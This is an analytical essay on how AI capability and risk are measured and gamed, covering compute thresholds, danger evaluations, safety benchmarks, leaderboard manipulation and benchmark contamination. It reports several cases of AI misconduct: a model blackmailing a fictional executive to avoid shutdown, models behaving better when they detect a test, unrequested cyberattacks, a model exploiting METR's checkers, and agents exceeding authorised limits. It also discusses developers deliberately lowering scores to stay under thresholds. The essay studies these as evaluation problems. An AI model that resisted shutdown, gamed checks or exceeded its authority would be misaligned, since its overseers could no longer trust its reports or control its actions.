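The figure is also hard to dispute. It is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of the time they are busy, and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, busy 40% of the time for 90 days, perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. An inspector with access to the purchase records and the schedule can check the figure. Other companies' results can't change it, whereas GPT-6 Astra's ECI score rose by three points within months of its release.

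California's legislature wrote these merits into the law. Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, taking into account how early and how simply a developer can tell that it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test of a finished model cannot tell a developer whether it is covered until the model has been built.

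Another merit, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is that few companies have to comply, because only a few can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. That advantage may not last. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

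### Should the threshold go up or down?

Ho and colleagues' estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year comes from the formula

C = k × ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods. They put k at 0.168 and found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models, which gives a yearly factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. An earlier study that Ho led, published in 2024, had put the factor at about 3 for the years 2012 to 2023.

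| Time since the threshold was right | Same capability at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The European threshold dates from 2023. On these figures, a developer could now match a model that only just crossed it then with less than 4% of the computation, and possibly with less than 0.5%. An informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found even faster declines, of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It measured how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone else has reached, which they can do partly by training on the leading models' answers. For a rule about danger, that speed may well be more relevant, because a weapon recipe is just as dangerous when it comes from the second company's model.

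The formula also implies that if a strict cap held training compute F fixed, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 of Ho and colleagues' units a year. That is about 7 ECI points, half the recent pace of 14. The estimate is very uncertain, since their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units corresponds to 2 to 12 points.

These are reasons to lower the threshold, yet most of the pressure in Brussels seems to come from the number of models above it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 and that experts and EU governments wanted an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year but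 gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which are supposed to catch dangerous models that the compute figure misses.

The two arguments conflict because they are based on different purposes for the threshold. A threshold meant to catch every model that can do a particular kind of harm has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to track the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow. California chose the second purpose, since its yearly review is meant to keep the definition at the frontier. But the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

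A rising threshold has some merit even for dangerous capabilities. Once an AI system has found a flaw in widely used software, engineers can fix the flaw, and the ability to find it becomes less dangerous. This works much less well for biology, because the human body can't be patched like software.

### Computation after training

A model can also improve after training, by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and picking the best. The thresholds don't count these gains. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs.

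Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more of its effort into the later stages of training. Yet GPT-5 is 0.56 units ahead in Ho and colleagues' data, or about a year of progress at the frontier. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have monitored the weaker one more closely.

Inference compute matters for dangerous abilities in particular. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave models increasingly large token budgets for attacking simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no additional training compute and no special skill needed from the person running the model.

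Small amounts of further training can also affect risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training run. It also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who thinks the link between compute and risk is so uncertain that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Hooker is right to criticize compute as a measure of risk, but regulators can still use it to decide which models to examine first. *Beyond Training* defends compute only as a preliminary screen of this kind. The examination itself has to rely on something other than compute.

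### Tests of specific dangers

The leading laboratories have written their own danger thresholds, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe theirs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Less than seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

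Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns groups with expert support and new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of CB-1. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

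Those two statements can both be true, but the company that sells the model judges where the line between them falls. Laboratory evidence is scarce. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted the steps of making a virus in a real laboratory, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. So few people finished that the trial can't exclude a moderate benefit, and the models are now old. Still, models were already scoring very well on written biology tests, which would have led most people to expect a bigger effect.

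AISI's tests of cyberattacks come closer to the real activity. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from the first search for weaknesses to full control. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI pointed out that the simulated network had no defenders and that the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that the model could take over a small, poorly defended network, but weaker evidence that it could take over a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

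These results have no common scale. OpenAI ranks its levels but doesn't define the distances between them. Anthropic gives yes-or-no judgements about what particular groups of people could do with a model's help. AISI counts the steps a model completes. Completing 22 of 32 steps doesn't put a model 69% of the way to OpenAI's Critical level, since nobody designed the steps to be equally hard, and OpenAI's definition refers to much better defended targets.

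The method behind the ECI could put several cyber tests on one scale, provided enough models had taken them. Adding biology tests to the same calculation would produce a general score that rises when a model improves at either, but it wouldn't show how many points of hacking skill are as dangerous as one point of skill at making viruses. That depends on how much harm each could do. SB 53 puts different harms under one definition by counting an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Building a scale from this would also require the probability of each kind of incident for each model, which no test provides.

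### One model can carry different risks

Even a perfect test of dangerous capability would leave out much of the risk. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so any difference in risk comes from the filters and from who is allowed to use each version.

Risk depends on at least four things: what a model can do, its propensity (what it tends to do), the safeguards around it, and who has access to it. For one kind of misuse, the relationship is roughly

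expected harm = attempts × share that gets past the safeguards × success rate × harm per success

Access mainly affects the number of attempts. Take two invented models, one strong and guarded, the other weaker and free for anyone to download with its safeguards removed:

| | Strong, guarded model | Weaker, unguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share past the safeguards | 1% | 100% |
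| Success rate | 80% | 20% |
| Successful attacks | 8 | 200 |

The weaker model does 25 times as much harm. Because the terms multiply, an index that averaged them would get cases like this wrong. A model with no users does no harm, however capable it is, but a high capability score would still raise its average.

The safeguard figure is also less reliable than it looks. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, someone who tries 300 variations has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The filter's protection therefore depends on whether the developer notices the repeated attempts and closes the account before one succeeds.

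The EU's AI Act recognises most of these factors. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, systemic risk under the Act grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depends on its autonomy, its access to tools, how the developer releases it, and whether users can remove its safeguards. The Commission's research centre has studied reach as a possible criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected partners because of its cybersecurity capabilities. But a developer can quickly change most of these factors, by opening access to the public or loosening a filter, while the model and its FLOP count remain the same.

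Propensity matters most when nobody intends harm, because the only attempts are then the times the model itself starts doing something it shouldn't. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. A capability index would not have detected the problem, and might have counted some of the behaviour as success.

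Propensity is hard to separate from capability in a test. The Next Web reported that AISI had run a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack through the software supply chain on targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Astra's rate was almost five times as high, which could mean that it was more inclined to break the rules, better at completing attacks, or both. For example, if both models had started an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73% of those and Sol in 16%, the results would have been about the same. Either explanation is alarming, but they call for different remedies, and distinguishing between them requires knowing how many attacks each model started.

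### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

If capability isn't risk, the obvious alternative is to average the benchmarks designed for safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, examined whether these benchmarks measure anything separate from capability.

The team measured each model's general capability as the first principal component of its scores on ordinary benchmarks, then correlated that measure with scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high. For example, more capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, largely because they know more. Scores on tests of social bias had little correlation with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more of the answers.

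A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be valid, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect. But the benchmark adds little to what a capability index already shows, and a developer could use it to present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues named safetywashing. An index built mostly from such benchmarks would have risen with every new model, including the ones that now worry AISI.

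Later work has found measures that depend less on capability. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In their tests, the rate of such covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model's abilities didn't change by anything close to a factor of 30, so the test must have measured mainly something other than capability.

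However, it measured test awareness as well as propensity. The trained model more often recognised that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this accounted for part of the improvement. Anthropic had met the same difficulty a few months earlier, when it gave Claude Opus 4 a chance to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to shut it down. The model did so in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that the scenario was a test. Behavioural tests will therefore underestimate the risk if a model behaves worse when it does not suspect that it is being tested.

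### When AI speeds up AI research

Another candidate is how much AI research is done by AI systems. This could shorten the time available to find and fix every other danger, though it isn't harmful in itself. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's own AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

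Anthropic acknowledges that its own models rated the work. A constant bias in those ratings can't explain the rise, though. If the models wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people had led, a true share of 22% would appear as 26%, but February's figure would have been at least 5%. A change in the raters, or in how staff recorded their work, could explain more of the rise. An outsider could check this by having people rate a random sample of projects from both months without seeing the dates.

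The index also doesn't show how much faster research has become. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, a speedup of about 1.35 times. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to lead half the work. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because its experiments still have to wait for chips.

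Anthropic's other test is based on results: whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. That is closer to what people worry about, but harder to establish. Progress could also speed up because a company bought more chips or hired better researchers, so the test requires an estimate of how fast it would have gone without AI. Showing that the acceleration is sustained also takes several months of data, and the acceleration would continue in the meantime. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is centred on exactly a doubling, but its range is too wide to show whether the company is above or below that threshold.

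The automation share is the better early warning of the two because it changes before the results do. It would be a poor way to compare companies unless they agreed on what "leading" a piece of research means.

### Grading companies and counting incidents

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies instead of their models. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment, information sharing and governance. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company got better than a D for "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling AI far more capable than people.

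The grades are useful for showing which companies publish little about how they handle risk. They are much less useful for measuring danger, because they ignore how dangerous each company's models are. A small laboratory with weak models and no written policies would get a bad grade even though it could do little harm. A good grade doesn't guarantee safety either. In July 2026 Anthropic, one of the two best-graded companies, disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

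Incident counts have the advantage of recording events that have actually happened. Stanford HAI's 2025 report used the AI Incident Database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. But the database collects mainly press reports, so the count also depends on how closely journalists look, as well as on how many people use AI. If use had doubled in that time, incidents per use would have fallen by 22%.

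A simple count also gives every incident equal weight. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the software company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. A database can record that attack as a single entry, just as it would a chatbot insulting a customer. Weighting incidents by harm would help, but it would still leave out the risk of disasters that haven't happened, just as a country's lack of nuclear accidents doesn't show whether its reactors are safe or it has been lucky.

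The new state laws should produce better data than press reports, because they require developers to report serious incidents to officials. California must publish anonymised summaries from January 2027. However, the laws define incidents narrowly. Most of the categories in California's SB 53 require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might not qualify.

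### What an average of dangers hides

Suppose someone overcame all these problems and rated two models from 0 to 100 on four dangers:

| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Escaping control | Manipulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Model B | 10 | 95 | 20 | 15 | 35 |

Both models average 35, but few people would want to release model B. Its low scores on dangers such as hacking don't offset its high score on biological weapons, because someone who plans to make such a weapon doesn't need the model to be good at hacking. If the index added six more categories and B scored 10 on each, its average would fall to 20, although it would be exactly as useful for making a weapon as before. The geometric mean is pulled down further by low scores, which is useful in a test of ability, but low scores here mean less danger, so it makes B look even safer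 than the average does.

The highest score is a better summary. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy and medium for persuasion, so it reported the model's overall risk as medium. But taking the highest score requires that the scores mean the same thing in every category, and there is no scale for judging whether "medium" for persuasion is as bad as "medium" for biological weapons. Setting a separate limit for each danger avoids this comparison, because whether a model exceeds the limit for biology doesn't depend on its score for persuasion.

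## What happens to the number once decisions depend on it?

A limit on a dangerous capability gives any developer near it a reason to influence the score. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, in work on monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his remark that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

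*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks. Developers can train on public data that includes the test questions, report only their good results, or tune a model to please whoever rates it. The more they do this, the more the score measures their efforts to raise it.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

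The regressional kind needs no bad faith. A score is ability plus error, so anyone who picks the highest score is partly picking a lucky error. Suppose models' true abilities average 50 with a standard deviation of 6, and the errors have a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a normal distribution, a model that scores 65 has an expected ability of

50 + (65 − 50) × 6² / (6² + 3²) = 62

A statistician who knows the size of the errors can correct for this, but the correction gets much harder when a few errors are huge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of G, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with *less* of the goal. Leaked test answers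 could have this effect. Most models gain nothing from them, but a few gain a lot, and a mediocre model that gains 30 points can rank above every model that gained nothing.

Extremal failure occurs when a relationship holds over the usual range but not beyond it. On a programming test with some faulty questions, a model raises its score from 30% to 60% by programming better, but going from 90% to 95% may take a lucky guess about which answers are marked correct on the faulty questions.

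In the causal kind, the score and the ability are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length. A developer who trains a model to score well with that grader will get longer answers that are no better.

By "gaming", most people mean adversarial failure, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. The adversary can be a developer who submits many versions of a model and publishes the one that happened to score highest. It can also be the model, as when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the checking programs in METR's time-horizon tests.

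### High scores sell, low scores avoid duties

Most known gaming is meant to raise scores, because a high score attracts customers and investors. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by scores on a single leaderboard.

A threshold that brings duties has the opposite effect. The developer now wants a low score, or a test that comes too late to matter. Carmakers have faced this incentive for decades, and in 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. AI developers have at least as many ways to influence a result:

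| Developer's choice | To raise the score | To lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Training | include the test questions | teach the model to refuse or fail such questions |
| Harness and effort | best tools, highest effort | bare interface, low effort |
| Version tested | the best of many variants | an early one, before the final training |
| Result reported | the best run | the worst run |
| Timing | just before launch | after the model is already in use |

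Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, so a score can be misleading even if the developer did nothing wrong.

Remedies for inflated scores may do nothing about deflated ones. Hiding the questions stops a developer from training a model on the answers, but not from making it underperform on purpose. A rule that counts only a model's average run stops developers from advertising their best run, but a safety regulator should care more about the best run, since one success proves that the model can do the task. In the earlier example of repeated runs, the best of five scored about 3.5 points above the average, and the worst would be as far below it. A developer could therefore advertise a model at one score and report a score about 7 points lower to a regulator, with both scores taken from real runs.

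A high score shows that the model can do the tasks if a tester has ruled out leaked answers, cheating and luck, but a low score may only show that nobody tried hard enough to get a better one.

There is little public evidence yet of AI developers deliberately keeping a score low. That isn't very reassuring, because the main legal duties still depend on training compute rather than on scores, so few developers have had a reason to try.

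### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of upward pressure on scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on an Elo-like scale, where a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million contests and 243 models. It found that some developers had tested many versions of a model in private and then published only the best result. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and 16 more on a separate one for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

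This works because a rating includes luck, and the highest of several ratings includes more of it. To show this, the team submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the company Cohere. One copy got 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena's *Our response* calls the 17-point difference ordinary statistical noise. It is, since each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. But because of that noise, a developer who may discard the lower of two such ratings gains about 6 points on average, with no improvement in the model.

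The two sides disagree much more about the size of the gain from many versions. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives about 100 extra points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the team chose the spread of its simulated ratings arbitrarily. Arena calculates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it vanishes as new votes arrive.

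Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about the versions. The best of 50 random draws lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly what chance alone would produce with 3,000 votes per version. The best of 20 draws lies about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is plausible only if voters actually like some versions more than others. Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove a real difference in appeal. Arena doesn't think they should, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

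That defence works if the version that Arena's visitors prefer is also better for everyone else. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that it isn't always. They trained models on a fixed budget and raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from 0% to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little.

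Arena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is not evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ratings. But Goodhart's law applies to their defence too, because a correlation among existing models may not hold once someone trains for the test. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train for a style of test without making the model much better in general, but weaker evidence about how much anyone gained on the real leaderboard.

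Developers also had very unequal access to the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable parameters shared 29.7%. Arena says any developer can submit as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

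Arena promised some changes, including marking a published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in if the developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel. The new votes should correct for luck, but they don't correct for selecting the version that best suits the tastes of Arena's voters. In its reply, Arena didn't accept the team's main demand, that it permanently publish the score of every version anyone submits.

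### Broken questions and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified has a different problem, because much of its content was on the internet before the benchmark existed. It consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 problems for faults, and scores on it became standard in launch announcements.

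In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details the description doesn't require, such as the name of a function | 35.5% |
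| Tests check features the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that had given a strong model trouble, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so a better programmer could have beaten it by only about three points.

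A model could still score higher by remembering its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that this parameter had probably appeared in a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months.

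OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. This proves contamination, the presence of test material in training data, but doesn't show how many points it added. It doesn't prove cheating either, since developers train on public code, which includes these repairs.

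Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which misleads customers, but tests that reject correct work make it look less capable, which is the more dangerous error when a safety decision depends on the result. OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. Leading models' success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts the recommendation. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the full set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

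The broken tasks can't all be unsolvable. If 30% were, no model could score above 70%, but the best one scored 80.3%. Lenient tests and copying explain part of this. The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The 80.3% therefore mixes programming skill with lenient marking and copying, and nobody can tell how much is due to each without marking the work again.

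### Did hidden questions expose gaming?

Artificial Analysis has responded to gaming by hiding more of its tests. Private test sets and withheld answers made up 20% of the Intelligence Index's weight in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5.

If public questions had inflated some models' scores, those scores should have fallen when the questions became private. The results roughly fit this, as the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5. The Chinese technology site IT之家 concludes that the new version removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public questions.

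However, version 5 also gave much more weight to long tasks in which a model uses tools. According to IT之家, Artificial Analysis links the wider gap to both changes. Open-weight models could have lost ground simply because they are worse at long tasks.

The results on individual tests allow a rough check. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the private 60% as AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode 2.0, AA-Omniscience and the answers to CritPt v2. But two of the widest gaps are on public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight entry, scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34%, about 25 points behind Opus. These two tests have weights of 10% and 15%, so they account for almost 7 points of the 12-point gap. Kimi made up a little of the difference on Terminal-Bench 4.0, also public, where it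 scored 67%, higher than any other model.

The private tests carry 60% of the weight but can account for only about half of the gap. If leaked questions had been the main reason for the open models' earlier scores, the gap should be wider on the private tests than on the public ones, and it doesn't seem to be. But a new public test may not have had time to leak, and Terminal-Bench-Science is still at version 0.1.

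Results on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test, are also evidence against a simple explanation based on gaming. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 28% on it and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%, although DeepSeek's model was 18 points behind Google's on the whole index.

The 12-point gap depends on counting Kimi, whose developer hadn't yet released the parameters when version 5 came out. Among models that people could download, the best score was 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

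A tester could measure the effect of exposure more cleanly by writing a large set of similar tasks, publishing a random half and keeping the rest secret. After a year, the tester could estimate each model's gain from exposure by how much higher it scored on the published half, since both halves would contain the same kind of task. Comparing those gains would also show whether closed models gain less from exposure than open ones, which the change to version 5 can't show.

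### How the World Bank altered its own ranking

People other than AI developers can also game an index. The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their rank. The Bank discontinued the report in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions.

To reconstruct what had happened, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers hired by the Bank, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. In October 2017 the draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th. China's result had improved in absolute terms, but countries ranked near it had improved more. Senior Chinese officials had been complaining about their rank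 for months, and the Bank was in sensitive negotiations with its member states over a capital increase.

The president's aides asked how China would rank if its data included Hong Kong's. It would have risen to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. Another idea was to count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of averaging the two, but the same rule would have lifted other countries as well. A small group of managers then looked for entries that were open to reasonable dispute and could be changed with little damage to the rest of the report. They changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, and its rank went back to 78th.

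*World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* reports that Georgieva said she disagrees "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. Machen and colleagues state that they don't accuse Chinese or other government officials of improper conduct.

Two years later, a director told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from the top of the list of most improved countries. Jordan's data turned out to be correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. The Saudi government was paying the Bank for advice at the time. BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that China should have ranked 85th, Saudi Arabia shouldn't have been the top improver, and Azerbaijan should have been among the top ten. In its closing statement, the World Bank (2021) said that trust in its research was vital.

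No government altered a figure, and everyone involved wanted a higher rank, so the case is weak evidence of how developers would behave near a threshold. It is much better evidence about the publisher. Countries were so close together that one point made a difference of seven places, the method left room for judgement, and the Bank needed something from the countries it was ranking. AI indices share at least the first two weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Intelligence Index in September, and AI models mark many of the answers using instructions the publisher writes.

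The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group drew lessons from the affair in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, which recommends combining such indicators with other measures and not using them as explicit targets for reform. It also recommends that publishers revise their methods at regular, predictable intervals. A schedule like that would have spared Artificial Analysis the question of why it changed its index the day after Astra's launch.

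### What the defences cost

Private tests are the usual remedy for contamination, but their main drawback is that outsiders can't find the mistakes. Engineers could read SWE-bench Pro's tasks and tests, and so discovered that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. A secret benchmark with the same faults might have stayed in use for years. A partial solution is to let a few outside reviewers see the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and to publish questions once they are no longer in use.

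Hidden test questions also become less secret as they are used. To test a closed model, the tester normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer who serves its own model on Chatbot Arena can collect every request the model receives there. A private benchmark can leak in the same way unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own computers and reveal nothing, so hidden tests may, over time, favour the closed laboratories. Developers can also fit a model to a test without seeing its questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and topics popular on Chatbot Arena.

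Replacing the questions regularly limits these leaks, but it costs money each time. The new questions also have to be as hard as the old ones, or the maintainers have to correct for the difference in difficulty, as the ECI does.

Independent runs deal with selective reporting. They can also confirm a developer's published score. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety checked its test setup by reproducing OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4 on that benchmark. If a developer wants a low score, an independent run helps only if the tester works hard to bring out the model's full ability. That means trying several harnesses, using high effort settings and perhaps training the model further, which takes more time, money and access than running a standard test once.

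A developer gains less from inflating one test score when an index averages several tests. If a test counts for a tenth of the index, raising its score by 10 points raises the index by only one point. Averaging is a poor defence against deliberately lowered scores, because the developer can pull the average below the limit by failing whichever test is easiest to fail. A rule that applies when *any* one of several tests crosses its limit is harder to evade, since the developer has to keep every score below its limit. However, such a rule also produces more false alarms. With five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly crossing its limit, a harmless model has a 23% chance of triggering the rule.

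Random audits and penalties for misreporting can deter developers from both overstating and understating their scores, if the penalties are large enough. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by keeping a model under a threshold, the regulator audits one model in ten, and an audit detects manipulation half the time. The fine would have to exceed $100 million / (0.1 × 0.5) = $2 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Auditing every model would lower that to $200 million but would cost the regulator ten times as much.

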